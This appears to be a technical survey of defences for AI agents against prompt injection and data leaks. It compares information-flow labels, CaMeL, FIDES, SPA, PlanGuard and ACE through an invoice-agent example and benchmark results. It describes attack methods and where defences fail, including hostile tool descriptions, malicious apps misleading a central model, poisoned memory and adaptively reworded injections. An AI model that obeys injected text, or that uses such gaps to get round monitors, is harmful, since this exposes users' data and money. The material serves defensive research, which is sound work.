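A user who approves the invoice plan hasn't seen the total or the text of the email, because neither exists yet. A runtime monitor can check both once they exist, before it allows a tool call. The monitor also needs a record of where each value came from, because an account number that the user typed looks just like one from a supplier's PDF.

### Labels on the invoices

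Information-flow control keeps that record by labelling data with its source and secrecy, and blocks actions that the labels forbid. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two labels. One marks a value as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. For the invoice agent, the company might start with these:

| Value | Trusted? | Who may read it |
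|---|---|---|
| The user's request, with the accountant's address | Yes | Anyone |
| The suppliers' invoices | No | Staff and the accountant |
| The settings file, with the passwords | Yes | IT staff |

Labels spread when the agent combines values. If it makes *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are. The people who may read *z* are those who may read both:

*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

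The total comes from the invoices, so it is labeled as untrusted and readable only by staff and the accountant. The summary gets the same labels. Labeling a language model's answer is harder, because nobody can reliably say which parts of the model's context shaped the answer. Costa and colleagues therefore give each answer the combined labels of everything the model read.

The monitor checks each tool call against two rules. A call with real consequences must depend only on trusted data, and a message may go only to people allowed to read its contents. The second rule can be written as *K* ⊆ *R*(*z*), where *K* is the set of recipients and *R*(*z*) is the set of people allowed to read the message's contents.

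Applied strictly, the first rule would stop the invoice agent from sending its email, because the summary is untrusted. A finer-grained version requires only that the choice of tool and the recipient's address come from trusted data. The agent can then email the accountant, but emailing a stranger on an invoice's instruction would still break both rules.

The second rule also prevents the leak in which three harmless skills send the settings file to the software's support desk. The failure report contains text from that file, so only IT staff may read it, and the monitor blocks the email. Neither rule stops a false total, because labels record where a number came from, not whether it is correct.

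Data can also affect a step without appearing in it. Suppose the agent emails the accountant only if an invoice contains the word "urgent". The supplier then decides whether the email goes out, even if the email contains nothing from the invoice. Costa and colleagues don't track this kind of influence, so someone who can see the sequence of tool calls may learn a little from the agent's decisions. They accept this because the stricter alternative would in effect ban any publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret.

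### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

If the planner reads even one invoice, its context becomes untrusted, and so does every call it makes afterwards. Both CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES deal with this by letting the planner decide how to use data it hasn't seen.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses two models. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program, and an interpreter runs it. For the invoice task, the program would open the files, add up the amounts, build the summary and send it to the accountant. When a step requires a model to read an invoice, the program passes the file to a quarantined model. That model has no tools and can't change the program, and the privileged model never receives its answer.

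In CaMeL, each value carries a record of its sources and permitted recipients, and each tool has a policy on what it accepts. Girrens and Wang (2026) note in *SPA* that these policies can express rules that simple labels can't. But the protection depends on someone writing every tool's policy correctly.

Someone also has to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the program must process results that its author hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools. It would be a bigger job for a skill library that users keep adding to.

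Costa and colleagues' FIDES keeps the usual loop in which the planner chooses one tool call at a time. When a tool returns data with stricter labels than the planner's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to the next tool without seeing the data.

If the planner needs a variable's contents, it can read them, but its later calls then count as untrusted. It can instead ask an isolated model a question about the contents and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so a policy may allow the planner to act on it even though it is based on untrusted text.

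In 2025, FIDES with suitable policies stopped every injection attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. With the policy checks turned off, attacks succeeded against both FIDES and the other planners, so hiding the data was not enough by itself. With the policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. The basic planner puts every tool result straight into its context, which restricts its later calls. Both models are now old, so the size of the advantage may have changed.

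In later tests of CaMeL, few attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed few of its tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared several defences on older attack cases and on newly generated ones. No attack succeeded on the older cases, even without a defence, because the underlying model was recent. On the new cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence, 2.5% with CaMeL and 7.5% with PromptArmor, which screens untrusted content before the agent processes it. But CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks, compared with 90% for PromptArmor.

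These percentages are consistent with one attack in 40 succeeding against CaMeL and three in 40 against PromptArmor. Chance could easily explain that difference, but not the gap of about 25 completed tasks. *AutoDojo* likewise found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall, but that it reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of five models. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

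### Labels that last until the next request

An agent with a memory can store an attack for later. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks on Monday for an invoice and tells the agent to keep the details. The invoice contains the attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. If the agent stored the number without its label, it can no longer distinguish that number from one the user supplied.

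The SPA system stores each value with its labels. Suppose an agent saves an invoice on Monday and plans its payment on Tuesday. The planner receives only a description of the stored item, such as "invoice details". The value itself comes back during execution with Monday's labels, so the payment tool can reject the account number as untrusted.

SPA calls its planner once per request and never lets it revise the plan. The plan uses a small language with six kinds of step, and a program traces labels through all of them before the first tool runs. The label of a step *s* that uses the values *x₁* to *xₙ* is

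λ(*s*) = *pc* ⊔ λ(*x₁*) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(*xₙ*),

where *pc* is the label of the conditions that led to the step, and ⊔ keeps the highest secrecy and the lowest trust. An email that goes out only if an invoice contains "urgent" therefore counts as untrusted, an influence that FIDES doesn't track.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, first as single requests and then as series of linked requests, with the label checks on and off. They also tried two kinds of planning. In concrete mode, the planner reads the installed tools' descriptions, so a malicious tool's description could influence the plan. In abstract mode, a model invents the tools it needs from the user's request alone, and SPA later matches them to installed ones. The table shows tasks completed when there was no attack.

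| Planning mode | Label checks | Single: tasks completed | Single: attacks succeeded | Linked: tasks completed | Linked: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Concrete | On | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Abstract | Off | 14.1% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Abstract | On | 6.7% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

In concrete mode, the label checks prevented four successful attacks out of 949 on single requests and cut task completion by 24 percentage points. The attack was a weak test of the checks because it mostly planted instructions in tool results, which SPA's planner never reads. The checks should matter more when an invoice contains a false account number but no instruction, a case the benchmark hardly covers. The study also has no undefended agent for comparison, so some of the resistance may come from the model, GPT-5.4-nano.

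The 0.2% for linked requests probably overstates the risk. It is about two runs, and Girrens and Wang report two runs in which the benchmark recorded a successful attack even though SPA had rejected the plan.

With the checks on, SPA rejected about 53% of plans for single requests, typically because they passed a tool's output to a tool that required trusted input. A plan to pay an invoice breaks that rule even if the invoice is genuine. Girrens and Wang suggest setting a separate trust requirement for each input, or raising a value's trust level after an explicit check. For example, the invoice agent could accept an account number after checking that it matches the company's supplier records.

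### When a tool's description is hostile

*PlanGuard* requires less preparation than a system of labels. Its isolated planner uses the user's request and the tool definitions to list the expected calls. A checker then allows any call that matches the list exactly and blocks calls to tools that aren't on it. If the tool is on the list but the inputs differ, a language model checks whether the difference is harmless, such as between two ways of writing "last week".

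On the 1,054 attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark, PlanGuard reduced the success rate from 72.8% to zero. The starting rate was high because the researchers had told the agent to obey any command in a tool result. Without the second model, the checker still blocked every attack, but it raised false alarms in 27% of cases in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding that model lowered the overall false-alarm rate to 1.49%.

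The zero therefore comes from the ban on unlisted tools. It is weak evidence of whether the second model would notice a changed payee in a payment the user did request. That model also reads the agent's reasoning, which text in an invoice may already have influenced.

PlanGuard's threat model covers hostile content that the agent retrieves, but not hostile tool definitions. Suppose a currency converter's description includes a requirement that every financial report also go to its archive tool. The isolated planner reads this description and could add the archive call to its list. If it does, the agent's later call matches the list exactly, and the checker approves it without consulting the second model. Keeping web pages and invoices away from the planner would not prevent this attack.

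One way to contain the harm is to run each app separately. IsolateGPT does this, but a central model still reads the apps' outputs to decide what to do next. *ACE*, a paper by Li, Mallick and colleagues from the NDSS security conference in February 2026, demonstrates attacks that exploit this with two taxi-fare apps, one of them malicious. In one attack, the malicious app returned a warning that criminals were using all fare apps, and the central model reported a technical error without calling the honest app. In another attack, the malicious app's output made the central model overstate the honest app's price.

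A third attack used the malicious app's description to make the planner leave out the rival app. Running apps in separate containers can't prevent these attacks if all the apps' text enters one model's context. The same applies to skills whose scripts run separately but whose SKILL.md files share a context.

ACE keeps app descriptions away from its first planner, and SPA's abstract mode adopts this approach. ACE also treats each result as data of a fixed type. When the malicious fare app returned a sentence instead of a number, the user saw an error for that app and the correct fare from the other app. Before the run, ACE checks that no app will receive data it isn't cleared for.

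In the InjecAgent tests, no injected instruction made ACE call an attacker's app, and ACE used the right app in 60 to 85% of cases, depending on the models. In 2,000 trials on a second benchmark, it called an attacker's app three times. Li, Mallick and colleagues don't count these as failures, because the app suited the user's task and the injection played no part. That is fair for a test of injections, but a malicious app can also suit the task, and ACE cannot detect its author's intent to harm.

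With GPT-4.1, ACE gave correct final results on 80 to 95% of tasks in a separate tool-use benchmark and took 12 to 21 seconds per request. The cost rose from 1 cent with one tool to 27 cents with 26 tools, mainly because a model has to compare each planned step with each plausible app.

SPA's abstract mode did much worse. About three-quarters of its runs failed because SPA couldn't match an invented tool to an installed one. The two results aren't directly comparable, because ACE's planner used larger models and received a trusted description of each test environment. SPA's tests also contained no hostile tool descriptions, so they measured the drawbacks of abstract planning but not the protection it is meant to provide.

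### Agents that hand work to other agents

In a multi-agent system, a hostile message can make the orchestrator call the wrong agent or call agents in the wrong order. This attack is called control-flow hijacking. ControlValve limits it by fixing the permitted order of calls at the start and allowing replanning only within that order.

Limiting the order of calls does not stop agents from passing each other false values, such as a false total from the invoice reader. Running CaMeL inside each agent leaves a similar gap, because nothing restricts the messages between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* proposes a version of CaMeL that also restricts those messages.

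### Attackers who adapt

Most of these scores come from fixed attacks, written without knowledge of the defence they would face, but real attackers can try again when an attack fails. Dongol cites Nasr and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. According to *AutoDojo*, the attackers in that work had full knowledge of the defence and large amounts of computing power, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time against many of the defences.

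*AutoDojo* tested a much weaker attacker. A language model rewrote each injection up to six times, and its only feedback was how often the previous versions had worked. The table shows the results for agents using GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier looks for injected text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | A model cleans tool results | 12.6% | 33.4% |
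| ProtectAI | A classifier looks for injected text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Rules limit the agent's calls, and a model looks for conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard is the clearest example of how a score on a fixed attack can mislead, because its score there looks perfect. The adapted attack's success against PIGuard also depends on the agent's model, and it was only 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

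Rewording an attack can help it get past a defence that judges how text looks, but shouldn't help against CaMeL, which tracks where data came from, provided that CaMeL's policies are right. PlanGuard combines both approaches, so an adaptive attacker would probably target its second model. PlanGuard's reported tests, like SPA's, used fixed attacks.

Attacks on filters also worked better when the user let the content decide more of what the agent should do. Against PIGuard, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified the action and all its details. The rate was 54.2% when the agent had to find out what to do from the content, as with a request to complete everything on a to-do list. An attacker can write the injection as an ordinary item on such a list. A request to "follow the month-end skill" also lets someone else's text determine the action.

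### Proofs and benchmark scores

Blocking every attack in a benchmark shows only that a defence works against those attacks, whereas a proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions. Costa and colleagues prove that their monitoring loop can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that secret data doesn't flow directly to places where outsiders can see it. Dongol's fence theorem, which concerns withdrawing tools before the agent reads untrusted content, has a machine-checked proof. Both proofs assume that the attacker can't tamper with tool descriptions, and neither would protect a system whose administrator has labelled a hostile source as trusted.

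The evidence for the other systems varies in strength. PlanGuard's design guarantees that retrieved text can't change its list of expected calls, but there is no such guarantee for the second model's verdicts. CaMeL's resistance to rewording follows from its design, though again only if the policies are correct. ACE checks its plans with exact rules, but the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and Li, Mallick and colleagues say they can't formally guarantee that the data protections hold. SPA uses a plan language that is easier to analyse, but its reported attack rates are still benchmark results.

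The table compares the requirements and drawbacks of each defence. The figures come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Must trust | Stops | Measured cost | Work to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Tool descriptions and policies | Injected steps and forbidden data flows | 27.5% of tasks completed in one 2026 test; slower than filters | A policy and an output format for each tool |
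| FIDES | Tool descriptions, labels and policies | Untrusted calls and direct leaks | 6.3% lower utility than a basic planner, with policy checks off | Labels and policies |
| SPA, concrete mode | Tool descriptions, labels and policies | Injected steps and forbidden flows, including in later requests | Completion falls from 53% to 29% when label checks are on | Labels and policies |
| ACE | The request and each app's clearance | Injected steps and interference between apps | 12 to 21 seconds per request with GPT-4.1 | A clearance for each app |
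| PlanGuard | Tool definitions and a model's judgement | Calls to unexpected tools | 1.49% false alarms; extra model calls | Very little |

### Which label should a skill get?

All these evaluations used tools or apps, not skills. The first difficulty with skills would be how to label SKILL.md. If the company labels the file untrusted, a system like FIDES hides its text from the planner, which then can't follow the procedure. If the planner opens the file anyway, the planner's later calls count as untrusted. If the company labels the file trusted, the skill's author can add steps to the plan, and the monitor will treat them as the user's own.

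The rule about readers still helps in the second case, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the plan. Suppose the company trusts a malicious mailer that adds a step to send every summary to an archive address. Only staff and the accountant may read the summary, so the monitor blocks the copy. Costa and colleagues likewise argue that this rule limits where data can go even when injected text controls a call. The rule would not stop the mailer from deleting the invoices, because deletion doesn't send data to anyone. To prevent that, the company would need a separate rule on deletion or an agent without a tool for deleting files.

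Labels also can't stop a skill's script from opening its own network connection. SPA can run tools in temporary containers that have no network access and can't change files. The invoice reader's script could run in one, since it only has to read PDFs and return amounts. The mailer needs the network, so the company could keep the mailer's scripts offline and give the agent a separate email tool that the monitor can check.
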